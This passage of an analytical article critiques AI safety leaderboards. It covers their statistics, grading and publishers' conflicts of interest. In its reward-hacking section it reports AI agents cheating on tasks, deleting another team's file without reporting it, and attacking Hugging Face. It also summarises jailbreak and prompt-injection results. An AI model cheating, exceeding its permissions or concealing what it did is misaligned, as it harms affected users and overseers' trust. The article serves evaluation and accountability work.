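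Readers can switch between an average view and a worst-case view, which keeps only each model's lowest score on each item. The worst-case view lowers scores by 14 to 37 points, but only five of the 153 pairs of models swap places. In one of those pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol leads gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, by 83.7 to 83.5 on average but trails it by 65.4 to 65.9 in the worst case.

Worst-case scores suit a reader who worries about determined attackers, who can keep rewording a request until something works. But some of the drop is arithmetic. A model that responds safely 90% of the time in each of five conditions will respond safely in all five only 59% of the time if its failures are independent, and adding more conditions would lower the score further.

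The worst-case view can also rely on scores from faulty test items. If a bad rewrite changes the request and the model scores poorly on it, the worst-case view keeps that score and discards the others. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten prompts still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the prompts about manipulation did.

A slider sets how much a model's capability counts against it. The formula is

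score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score, c is the model's score on Artificial Analysis' capability index and w is the slider's position. Take a capable model with s = 84 and c = 50, and a weak one with s = 72 and c = 10. The capable model leads at w = 0, but the weak one overtakes it at about w = 0.21. The idea behind the slider is reasonable, because harmful help from a more capable model can do more damage. At w = 1, however, the score no longer depends on how the model behaved, and a model that could do nothing at all would get full marks.

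The controls leave some important weights fixed. The overall score is the plain average of the four risk scores. Only one benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions, measures loss of control, so it makes up a quarter of the overall score. Each of the dozen or so manipulation benchmarks makes up about 2%.

The dashboard reports over-refusal, measured by how often models answer legitimate security questions, but gives it no weight in the grades. In the paper's overview of developers, Anthropic's models score 73.3 for cyber offence and xAI's score 71.2. On the legitimate questions, Anthropic's score 54.6 and xAI's score 76.9. A corporate security team that cares about both would rank xAI above Anthropic unless it gave the cyber offence score more than 91% of the weight.

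Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people, recruited informally, to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Sixteen said they understood how changing the capability weight affects the ranking, but only ten said they understood what the scores don't represent. These are self-reports, and nobody tested what the participants understood. Still, anyone who publishes adjustable scores should probably spend more effort on explaining the scores' limits than on adding controls.

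### Where letter grades begin and end

The dashboard also turns each score into one of fifteen grades from F- to A+. The published grades fit equal bands of about 6.7 points. Meta's 33.9 gets a D+ and DeepSeek's 31.6 gets a D, while Google's 50.9 and Alibaba's 48.3 both get a C even though they are further apart. With these bands, Anthropic's overall 73.5 is less than 0.2 points above the cutoff for a B+.

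Fewer, wider bands hide larger score differences. With five equal bands of 20 points, xAI at 59.6 and Alibaba at 48.3 would both get a C, and xAI would miss a B by 0.4 points. MLCommons has five grades and applies the same bands with and without attacks. A system near the top of a band can therefore lose several points under attack and keep its grade, while one near the bottom can drop a grade after losing a fraction of a point.

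Grades help readers who don't know whether 60 out of 100 is good. But the publisher should fix the boundaries before it sees the results, print the score next to the grade, and give both grades when the margin of error crosses a boundary, as in "C+ or B-" instead of "C+" for xAI.

### FAR.AI's cost to break a model

A threshold can also determine what counts as a failure. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe how FAR.AI ranked four proprietary models in July 2026 by the cost of getting past their safeguards. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester designed 500 more. The harmful requests cover five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 in each.

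An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%). To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If the attack worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 more, and ran the full set only if it passed again.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
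|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The other two models' costs can't be calculated this way because the search found none. Timm and colleagues instead worked out how common universal jailbreaks could be without the search finding any. If 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would need at least 333 attempts on average. Multiplying that number by the price per attempt gives a lower bound on the cost.

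The bound depends more on how long FAR.AI searched than on how safe either model is. If it had tried ten times as many attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times higher, although the models would have been no safer. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 bound for every combination of model and domain where they found nothing, even though the models' prices differ.

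Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore tied, but they may not be equally secure. If one random attack in 2,000 worked on one model and none worked on the other, a search of 1,000 random attacks would still find no successful attack on either about 61% of the time. Publishers therefore have no basis in this evidence for ranking one above the other.

The $14,200 figure is a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If the true average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,500.

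The dollar figures for the weaker models also depend on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24. The figure rises to $206 when the technical report allows for near-duplicates and models an attacker who screens attacks cheaply before confirming them, and to $954 if the attacker skips the screening.

Grok remained the cheapest model to break, and Gemini the next cheapest, under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the order is much more robust than the cost estimates. FAR.AI's headline gap of "over a hundredfold" is less robust. Without screening, Grok's median cost across the domains is $925, and the gap is at least 15-fold.

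In biology all four models tie, because none of the random attacks was universal there. The 75% threshold may be part of the reason. FAR.AI's staff checked the judge and found that it had missed a third of the successful attacks in biology. At that rate, it would count only about 48 successes for an attack that worked on all 72 requests, fewer than the 54 needed to pass. In cyber, where the judge missed 11%, it would count about 64, enough to pass. These error rates come from small samples, and ten expert attacks did pass the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But the tie is weak evidence that Grok 4.5 protects against biological misuse as well as Claude does.

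FAR.AI acknowledges three limits to its figures. Finding no universal jailbreaks in a model does not certify it as secure, because the search left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be the most effective against strong safeguards. The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating actual prices. Nobody checked whether the harmful responses were accurate or would have helped a real attacker.

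### How much chance could change a score

Every score from a limited number of prompts has a margin of error. Suppose a model fails 2 of 24 prompts, the number of starting prompts per hazard in the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark. The measured rate is 8.3%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 26%. This is the Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues also use and which works better than the textbook formula when failures are rare. For a measured rate p from n prompts, its limits are

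(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

When a model never fails, a simpler rule gives the upper limit on its failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. No failures in 24 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 12%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a publisher needs about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

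Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but many test suites contain several versions of the same request. If the results within each group of m versions have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if the 24 prompts are six requests in four wordings each, with a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to about seven independent prompts, and the interval around 8.3% widens to between 1% and 45%.

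Cisco ran nearly 7,000 attacks across only about 1,400 conversations, or roughly 95 conversations per model if it divided them evenly. If each conversation counted as one result, Nova 2 Lite's 8% would have an interval of about 4% to 16%. That interval overlaps with the whole range of the Claude models, so Nova's first place in conversations may be luck.

FAR.AI's more detailed cost estimate makes a similar correction for attacks that share techniques. For equally weighted attacks, it divides the square of their number by the sum of their pairwise overlaps, counting each pair twice and each attack's overlap with itself as 1. Ten working jailbreaks that each share half their techniques with every other would count as 100 / 55, or fewer than two distinct ones. The headline counts of 63 and 18 don't include this correction. If the 1,000 random attacks were equivalent to only 100 independent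 ones, the intervals for Grok and Gemini would overlap, although the expert attacks point to the same order.

A ranking depends on differences between models, and a difference is less certain than either score. Alder initially gave 4 unsafe responses to 100 harmful prompts, and Birch gave 9. The 95% interval for the difference runs from Alder being about 12 percentage points safer to Birch being about 2 points safer, so 100 prompts are too few to tell which model is safer.

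Comparing the models prompt by prompt is more precise, because prompts that both models fail don't help distinguish them. In the best case for Alder, Birch failed the same four prompts as Alder, plus five others. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as five to zero one time in 16. This suggests that Alder is better, but most statisticians would want stronger evidence before concluding that it is.

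### Publish a range of ranks

Scale AI deals with close scores by letting models share a rank. Each model's rank in its table of 26 equals one plus the number of models whose whole interval is better than that model's. This rule gives only the best rank that a model might deserve, and it can miss real differences. For example, the intervals for o3 and Llama 3.1 405B overlap slightly, even though their scores differ by 4.6 points and the margin of error on that difference is only 3.8.

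A range of ranks is more informative. For each pair of models, compare the gap with √(a² + b²), where a and b are the margins of error of the two scores. If the gap is larger, treat the difference as real. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. This gives the following ranges for the top six of the 26, assuming that Scale AI's margins are the usual 95% ones:

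| Model | Risk score | Scale AI's rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 ± 2.34 | 1 | 1–2 |
| o3 | 16.01 ± 2.68 | 1 | 1–4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 ± 2.71 | 2 | 2–6 |
| o1 | 19.38 ± 2.85 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.61 ± 2.73 | 2 | 3–7 |
| o4-mini | 21.49 ± 3.06 | 2 | 3–8 |

These ranges are approximate. All the models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would probably narrow the ranges. But 26 models make 325 pairs, and if all the models were equally safe, about 16 pairs would look different by chance. A stricter test for each pair would correct for this and widen the ranges.

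A publisher that holds the results for each prompt can do better with a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts as large as the test suite, allowing repeats, and keep different versions of the same request together.
2. Recompute every model's score on that sample and rank the models.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. For each model, publish the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks.

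The bootstrap doesn't work for models with no failures. Every sample drawn from a perfect record is also perfect, so the model would come first every time and its rank would look certain. Publishers should use the 3/n limit for such models and show them as tied with any model whose failure rate could plausibly be as low.

The ranges above cover only the effects of chance. A publisher that combines several scores should repeat the calculation with at least one other reasonable weighting, since equal weights moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from first to ninth, well outside its range of 1–2. Ranks also go out of date as a table grows. Scale AI's newer chart has more than 50 entries, and o1's score of 19.38, which placed it joint second among 26 models, now places it joint 16th.

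## Find out who pays the publisher and what else it sells

A publisher can compute every rank correctly and still favour a company through its choice of tests, models and thresholds. Money is the usual reason to suspect those choices, but financial ties can bias scores in either direction. A publisher that sells evaluations to OpenAI has a reason to go easy on OpenAI, while one that sells filters has a reason to make every unfiltered model look dangerous, including OpenAI's. A reader who knows only that a publisher has a conflict of interest can't tell whether its scores are likely to be too lenient or too harsh.

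### What each tie would do to a ranking

| Tie | Result the publisher would prefer |
|---|---|
| Ranked developers buy its services | Good scores for customers, and perhaps bad ones for developers it hopes to sign up |
| It sells filters or other protection | Bad scores for unprotected models, whoever made them |
| A developer owns part of it | Good scores for the owner and bad ones for the owner's rivals |
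| A developer pays it to build a benchmark | A test that suits the funder's models, or that the funder sees first |
| A developer gives it early access and can withdraw it | Mild or late publication of bad results |
| It shares a director with a developer | Nothing that embarrasses the developer or the director |

Early access is the easiest of these to overlook because it need not involve payment. Outside evaluators work under a "lopsided power dynamic" and without uniform rules, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Future of Life Institute recorded that outside groups testing an early Anthropic snapshot could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their text. Testers who hope to be invited back may leave out criticism without being asked to.

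Developers can also invite outside review while keeping control of the tests. OpenAI retrained copies of gpt-oss to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Because the work was expensive, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the tests, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. The assessors recommended useful improvements over several weeks, but OpenAI had designed the experiment.

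### How a tie can act without a false number

UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, argues that outside evaluators should be free of conflicts "in choosing which risks to evaluate for". Cisco's tests of 15 proprietary models show how much that choice can matter. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% in conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. A publisher that wanted to make GPT-5.4 look safer could run only single-message tests and report the results accurately.

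Choosing which models to list, and in which configuration, has a similar effect. Attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in 88.3% of conversations with its reasoning mode off and in 43.5% with it on. A publisher that lists Grok only once could fairly report either figure.

Thresholds can be just as selective. Cisco recommends a manual review of any model whose failure rate is more than 15 points higher in conversations than in single messages. GPT-5.4 exceeds that limit. Amazon's Nova Micro failed more often than GPT-5.4 in both tests, but it stays under the limit because its rate falls from 64.9% in single messages to 30.9% in conversations. Nothing suggests that Cisco chose the rule to spare Amazon, but a publisher with a reason to spare Amazon could have defended the same rule.

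A headline claim can overstate the result. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* opens by saying that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", which was true only of universal jailbreaks. An attack that worked on 53 of a domain's 72 requests would have narrowly missed counting as universal, so the models may have failed many times.

Timing is harder to check from outside. A publisher can launch a table just after a customer's new release, or delay it until the customer has fixed a problem. Gray Swan launched its tracker about two weeks after the dates on its reports for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. A launch at the start of November would have left out the model that now leads on reward hacking and Google's best entry in that ranking. Gray Swan may simply have wanted to include the newest models, but a publisher should set its launch date and its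 cutoff for new models before seeing the scores.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched the tracker on 1 December 2026. Its 17 benchmarks cover chemical and biological misuse, cheating by agents, sycophancy, ideological bias and other risks. Gray Swan also runs the Arena, where people compete publicly for prizes by trying to break models. The 19 competitions held since September 2024 have included 8.5 million conversations, and they supply attacks for the benchmarks.

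| Test | What the percentage measures | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (cheating to complete a task) | Share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection (instructions planted in what an agent reads) | Chance that at least one of 15 attacks works | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |
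| Arena competition, November 2026 | Successful breaks per attempt | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward-hacking test that places agents in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%.

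Astra's first place is less secure than the gap between the top and bottom of the table suggests. If the agent cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24, its average would be 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol is close behind Astra at 1.1%, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The tracker covers the models unevenly. It has reports on 78 models but reward-hacking scores for only 20, probably because many models are older than the test. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. The November competition lists 26 tested models but ranks 24, with no explanation on the home page. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, so it should be able to account for the other two.

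#### What the press reports got right and wrong

The model names and percentages in the press match the tracker's home page wherever both give them. The one apparent disagreement is over whether xAI or SpaceXAI makes Grok 4.7, but those are two names for the same developer. Some reports do misdescribe what the percentages measure. Faisal writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of scenarios, which isn't possible with 25 scenarios, because the figure is an average share of runs.

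Faisal also writes that attackers succeeded against NVIDIA's Nemotron "in 94.3% of 15 attempts". InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of TechCrunch's report, makes clear that the figure is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance q of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − q)^15, and 94.3% would correspond to a q of about 17%.

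For its weapons tests, the tracker's home page gives the chance of a break in one attempt, which produces much smaller numbers. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% on chemical misuse and Gemini 4 Neon scores 5.7%. By the same formula, their chances of a break within 15 attempts could be as high as 19% and 59%. Both ways of reporting are legitimate, but Nemotron's 94.3% and Neon's 5.7% aren't directly comparable because the first covers 15 attempts and the second covers one.

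The headlines also depended on the choice of test. InternetUA led with the finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents cheat much less than their rivals. iAfrica's headline described open models as "Faring Worst". That is true of prompt injection, but the two worst models on reward hacking were closed.

Gray Swan announced 12 more benchmarks, built with NVIDIA, at the same time. Faisal describes them as additions to the tracker's 17, while InternetUA presents them as a separate open resource for assessing open-weight models, so it is unclear whether the tracker has 29 benchmarks.

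#### Gray Swan's customers and partners

Gray Swan sells evaluations to the kind of company it ranks. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers private red teaming, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses. It also offers scores that compare a model's checkpoints (versions saved during training) with each other and with other companies' models. The benchmarks it offers include indirect prompt injection.

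A developer could use this service to test many checkpoints and release the one that Gray Swan's attacks break least often. The model's public score would then probably overstate how well it resists other people's attacks, just as the best score among ten variants overstates how good that variant is. Customers would have this advantage over non-customers even if no one at Gray Swan did anything wrong.

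The Arena could add to customers' advantage. Gray Swan offers them challenges on the risks they care about and "full access to results", which presumably includes the attacks that worked. A developer could train a model on those attacks before it faces similar ones in the tracker. This would make the model safer against such attacks, so its better score would be partly deserved, but a model from an equally careful developer that isn't a customer might rank lower.

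Gray Swan also works closely with several developers. A 2026 paper on indirect prompt injection by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues has nine authors from Gray Swan, eleven from Meta, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. NIST, the American standards agency, describes the project as a partnership that also involved British and American government institutes. Online notes titled *gray swan* describe another collaboration, in which Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for prompt injection. The two companies found and corrected grading errors in the benchmark, and the published numbers use the new grading. Correcting errors is right, but only a developer that works with the tester can point out errors that hurt its own score.

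The company's most direct link to a ranked developer is its co-founder, Zico Kolter. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes him as an OpenAI board member. In 2024, OpenAI named him chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which may oversee OpenAI's decisions on whether a model is safe enough for the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A poor score for GPT-6.2 Astra would have reflected badly on a customer's product and on a body that Kolter has led.

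Neither InternetUA nor Faisal mentions Kolter's board seat, though both quote him and lead with an OpenAI model in first place. The seat is public knowledge, so nobody hid it, but the readers who needed to know about it weren't told, and a line beside the ranking would have fixed that.

Two items in the tracker's 2 December change list also need explaining. One is a "Meta credit" on the reward-hacking benchmark, which could mean money, staff time or data. The other is a prompt-injection result for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet since 2024 for language models it hardens against attack. If the entry is a hardened version of NVIDIA's model, Gray Swan is ranking its own product and advertising it by comparison with the plain Nemotron's 94.3%.

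#### What Gray Swan's policy can and can't rule out

InternetUA reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the results. Gray Swan also has a written conflict-of-interest policy, linked from the tracker's home page. These safeguards mean that a developer can't simply buy a benchmark result or veto a bad one.

Self-funding is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the publisher's own money may come from the companies it ranks. If most of Gray Swan's income came from three ranked developers, they would in effect be paying for the tracker, though not for any particular score. Readers would learn more from the share of revenue that comes from ranked companies than from the word "self-funded". They also need to know who paid for the twelve benchmarks built with NVIDIA, since a promise about public evaluations may not cover them.

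The policy should name the customers whose models are ranked, include a rule on whether they see results before publication, and state whether Kolter takes part in decisions about OpenAI's models. If it doesn't cover these points, a promise of editorial control means only that Gray Swan's own managers, who have the ties, make the decisions.

#### Whether the results show bias

OpenAI's models lead on reward hacking, and one of them was the hardest to break in the November competition. Favouritism towards Kolter's other institution could produce these results, but so could good work by OpenAI. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had a strong reason to train its models not to cheat, and it writes that it has since demanded stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

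Google's lead on prompt injection doesn't rule out favoritism, even though no Google employee is on Dziemian and colleagues' author list. Google may buy Gray Swan's services without writing papers with it. And a publisher that wanted to help OpenAI could favor it on one prominent benchmark and leave the rest alone.

NVIDIA's last place doesn't clear Gray Swan of bias either. NVIDIA is a partner, so crude favouritism would have moved its Nemotron model up. But NVIDIA makes its money mainly from chips, and it may care more about convincing customers that open models can be fixed than about where one of them ranks. Gray Swan sells protection as well as evaluations, and a weak open model is good for that business. PulseAugur lists Gray Swan's Cygnal, which enforces policies on AI systems. Its likely buyers include companies that host an open model themselves, the group Kolter told TechCrunch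 he had in mind.

Overall, Gray Swan's incentives would favour a table in which the big closed developers do well and open models do badly. The prompt-injection results fit that pattern, but an unbiased test could easily produce them too, because open models usually come without the filters that closed developers add. The reward-hacking results fit the incentives less well, since Grok and a Gemini model did worse than all four open models.

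Some invented probabilities show how little these patterns can settle. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that Gray Swan favours OpenAI, and that an OpenAI model would come first on reward hacking 90% of the time if the test were biased and 50% of the time if it were fair. Seeing an OpenAI model come first then multiplies the odds of bias by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which raises the probability from 10% to about 17%. If Google would lead on prompt injection 20% of the time under a biased test and 40% under a fair one, seeing it lead halves the odds and brings the probability back down to about 9%.

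Testing models from Gray Swan's customers and non-customers on another organisation's benchmark of the same behaviour would give better evidence. If the customers' advantage shrinks there, something about Gray Swan's tests favours their models, even if nobody intended it.

### Rankings from companies that sell protection

RiskRubric.ai publishes free risk grades for AI models. The Cloud Security Alliance, Noma Security, Harmonic Security and Haize Labs made it, according to *RiskRubric.ai Launches as First AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (2025). The alliance is an industry association, and the other three sell security or testing for AI. Enkrypt AI publishes a safety leaderboard and sells red teaming and guardrails (filters and similar controls). Superagent, the company behind Lamb-Bench, sells protection for AI agents. A free ranking brings these companies to the attention of potential buyers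 who are worried about a model.

A company that sells protection for AI models has an interest in showing that every model fails, because if only some did, buyers could switch to a safer one instead. Cisco, which sells AI security, drew a conclusion from its own tests that suits its business. It argued that because no model is safe against persistent attackers, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", with guardrails and monitoring.

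That may be good advice, but Cisco's data also support two cheaper remedies. The best model failed in 7.89% of conversations and the worst in 88.30%, so changing models could remove most of the risk. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its failures at no extra licence cost. A buyer should read a vendor's results before its recommendations, because the results may help even if the buyer purchases nothing from that vendor.

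LatticeFlow AI's *open genai models proven secure for enterprise adoption new evaluation shows* makes a more positive version of the same sales argument. The company tested five open models with and without guardrails. Security scores rose from as low as 1.8% without guardrails to 99.6% with them, while the models kept more than 98% of their quality of service. LatticeFlow sells assessments of AI risk, so both figures suit its business, and the low starting score makes the improvement more impressive.

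The 99.6% is meaningful only if the guardrails were tested on attacks they weren't built to stop. A filter tuned on the test attacks could block nearly all of them and miss a new one. Buyers should ask who configured the guardrails, whether that person had seen the test attacks, and how the guardrails did against attackers who knew about them.

### When model makers build or buy the tests

Three safety projects appeared on 1 December 2026, and NVIDIA was involved in all of them. It contributed to the twelve benchmarks in Gray Swan's tracker and to the risk taxonomy of the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, and the third project, Model Risk Bench, is its own suite.

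At its conference in Washington, NVIDIA presented Model Risk Bench, which Microsoft helped to develop. It combines definitions of risks, tests for them, and extra training to correct any weaknesses found, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Contributors include Cisco, Scale AI, Hugging Face, Reflection, Inflection AI and Hirundo, all partners in an alliance that NVIDIA founded in July and the Linux Foundation took over in September.

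The suite is on GitHub, so outsiders can inspect it, and the Linux Foundation, which hosts the alliance, is more neutral than NVIDIA. But the partners decided which risks to define, and several of them make models or sell security. NVIDIA probably benefits most when companies feel safe running open models, since most of them will do so on NVIDIA chips. It therefore has a reason to prefer headline measures of risks that extra training can fix over measures of risks with no known fix, such as somebody retraining an open model to remove its safeguards.

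NVIDIA is also due to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face hosts open models and public test sets, such as the released half of FORTRESS. As its owner, NVIDIA could influence which leaderboards visitors see and which results appear beside a model's download button. It couldn't alter the public test sets unnoticed, because many people have copies.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes widely used software for finding security flaws in AI applications. Companies can use it to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals, so they should now check whether the software's default tests change in ways that help OpenAI.

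Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 for about $14.3 billion, without voting rights, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale AI ranks Meta's and its competitors' models on FORTRESS, where its rule for close scores moved Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from fifth to joint second. The rule also lifted OpenAI's o4-mini from sixth, and Chatbot Arena has used it too, so there is no good reason to think Scale AI adopted it for Meta. Still, the choice of rule helped a part-owner's model, and few readers would notice it.

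Within days of Meta's investment in Scale AI, Reuters reported that Meta's rival Google, which was Scale AI's largest customer, planned to leave over the deal. Losing a customer can change a publisher's incentives as much as gaining an investor can. The investment gave Scale AI a reason to be lenient with Meta, and Google's departure removed a reason to be lenient with Google.

### Testers that also sell training data

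Scale AI's main business has been selling training data to developers, which creates a conflict of interest even when a ranking includes none of its owners. Suppose a company hires chemists to write harmful requests and example refusals, and sells this data to a developer. It then hires some of the same chemists, with much the same instructions, to write a private safety test. Even if no test questions leak, the developer's model has learned from the same people's idea of a dangerous request, so it will probably do better than a rival's model trained on other people's examples.

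Neither secret prompts nor a published hash would solve this problem. Keeping the prompts secret makes it worse in one respect, because outsiders can't compare the test with the data the company sells.

A developer that has paid for safety data also wants to report a better safety score afterwards, and the seller can supply both the data and the score. If the score doesn't improve, the seller's product looks bad. A publisher that sells safety data should disclose which ranked developers bought it, and should use different writers for the test than for the data. The best check, also suggested for Gray Swan, is whether customers keep their lead on a test from a company that sold them nothing.

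### FrontierMath

The clearest documented failure to disclose a tie involves FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the non-profit research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed hundreds of unpublished problems, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI's paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark until after that announcement, when Epoch AI added a note thanking the company.

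In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI wrote under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who contributed hadn't known about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

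Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Epoch AI was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer that can see the answers can raise its score without training on them, by using them to choose between versions of a model or to find the settings that score best. A promise not to train on the problems covers neither use. Readers in December could only compare o3's 25% with the earlier 2%, and didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test.

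Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Outsiders couldn't tell how much access had raised the earlier score, if at all, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power, the set of problems had changed, and the released model wasn't the one announced in December.

The 50 protected problems could reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model has a true score of 25% on both the 250 problems its developer had seen and the 50 it hadn't. Chance alone would often separate the two measured scores by several points, because the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6.7 points. Only a gap of more than about 13 points, or two standard deviations, would be convincing.

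OpenAI funded a hard test that might not otherwise have existed, and Besiroglu's reply was franker than most corporate apologies. The harm came from the delay in disclosing the funding, which denied readers a reason for caution when they most needed it and the mathematicians a chance to refuse to contribute.

### Non-profits, consortia and universities

A non-profit publisher can still have ties to a developer, as Epoch AI and FAR.AI do. On its finances and policies page, *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI states that it works with organisations building frontier models and charges them for its services. It reasons, sensibly, that free work would use charitable money to subsidise private companies. FAR.AI publishes its financial statements and describes its independence safeguards as strict, but its leaderboard may rank paying customers, as Gray Swan's may.

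FAR.AI's customers could also benefit from the threshold it published with the leaderboard. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, a model that fails the standard is open to known techniques that other leading developers already defend against. Basing the standard on existing defences is a fair way to choose one that companies can meet. It also means that the developers with the best defences partly set the standard, and that those who fail it have a reason to hire an organisation like FAR.AI.

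Donors can have stakes in developers as well. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, claims that the main funder of the non-profit SaferAI is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early $124 million investment in Anthropic. It adds that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI rates twelve companies on 65 criteria, the same numbers as in the study by Stelling and colleagues, in which Anthropic came first. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index scored Anthropic above OpenAI.

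The newsletter's claims come from a single source, and it also reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, which is evidence against favouritism. Stelling and colleagues also published quotations that readers can use to check whether Anthropic got credit that a rival with similar wording didn't, and few publishers of model rankings offer anything as easy to audit.

A consortium's paying members compete with each other, which limits favouritism, since Google would object to a test designed to help Microsoft. But competition doesn't protect against choices that suit all the large members. MLCommons' AILuminate is a single-message test, and SC Media reports Cisco's warning that relying on such tests alone risks "safetywashing". OpenAI and Google take part in MLCommons, and in Cisco's study both companies' models did far better on single messages than in conversations. Gemini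 3 Pro's failure rate rose from 18.1% to 73.3% in conversations. Single messages are also cheaper and simpler to score, which is probably the main reason for using them. Cisco isn't a neutral critic either, since it contributes to a rival suite and sells AI security products.

University researchers can sell filters even though their universities don't. Gray Swan co-founders Matt Fredrikson and Kolter, for example, are both professors at Carnegie Mellon University. Academics may also receive grants or free model access from developers, and testing dozens of proprietary models without such help is expensive. A university's name doesn't show who funded its ranking or where else the researchers work, so the funding statement and each author's outside jobs are worth reading before the table.

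## Rules that keep rating apart from selling

A publisher that earns money from the developers it ranks can address this conflict of interest in several ways, from printing a disclosure below the ranking table to giving up those customers. The remedies below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones generally cost more.

| Remedy | Conflict it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
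| Disclose the tie | None, though readers can allow for it | Very little, unless a contract requires secrecy |
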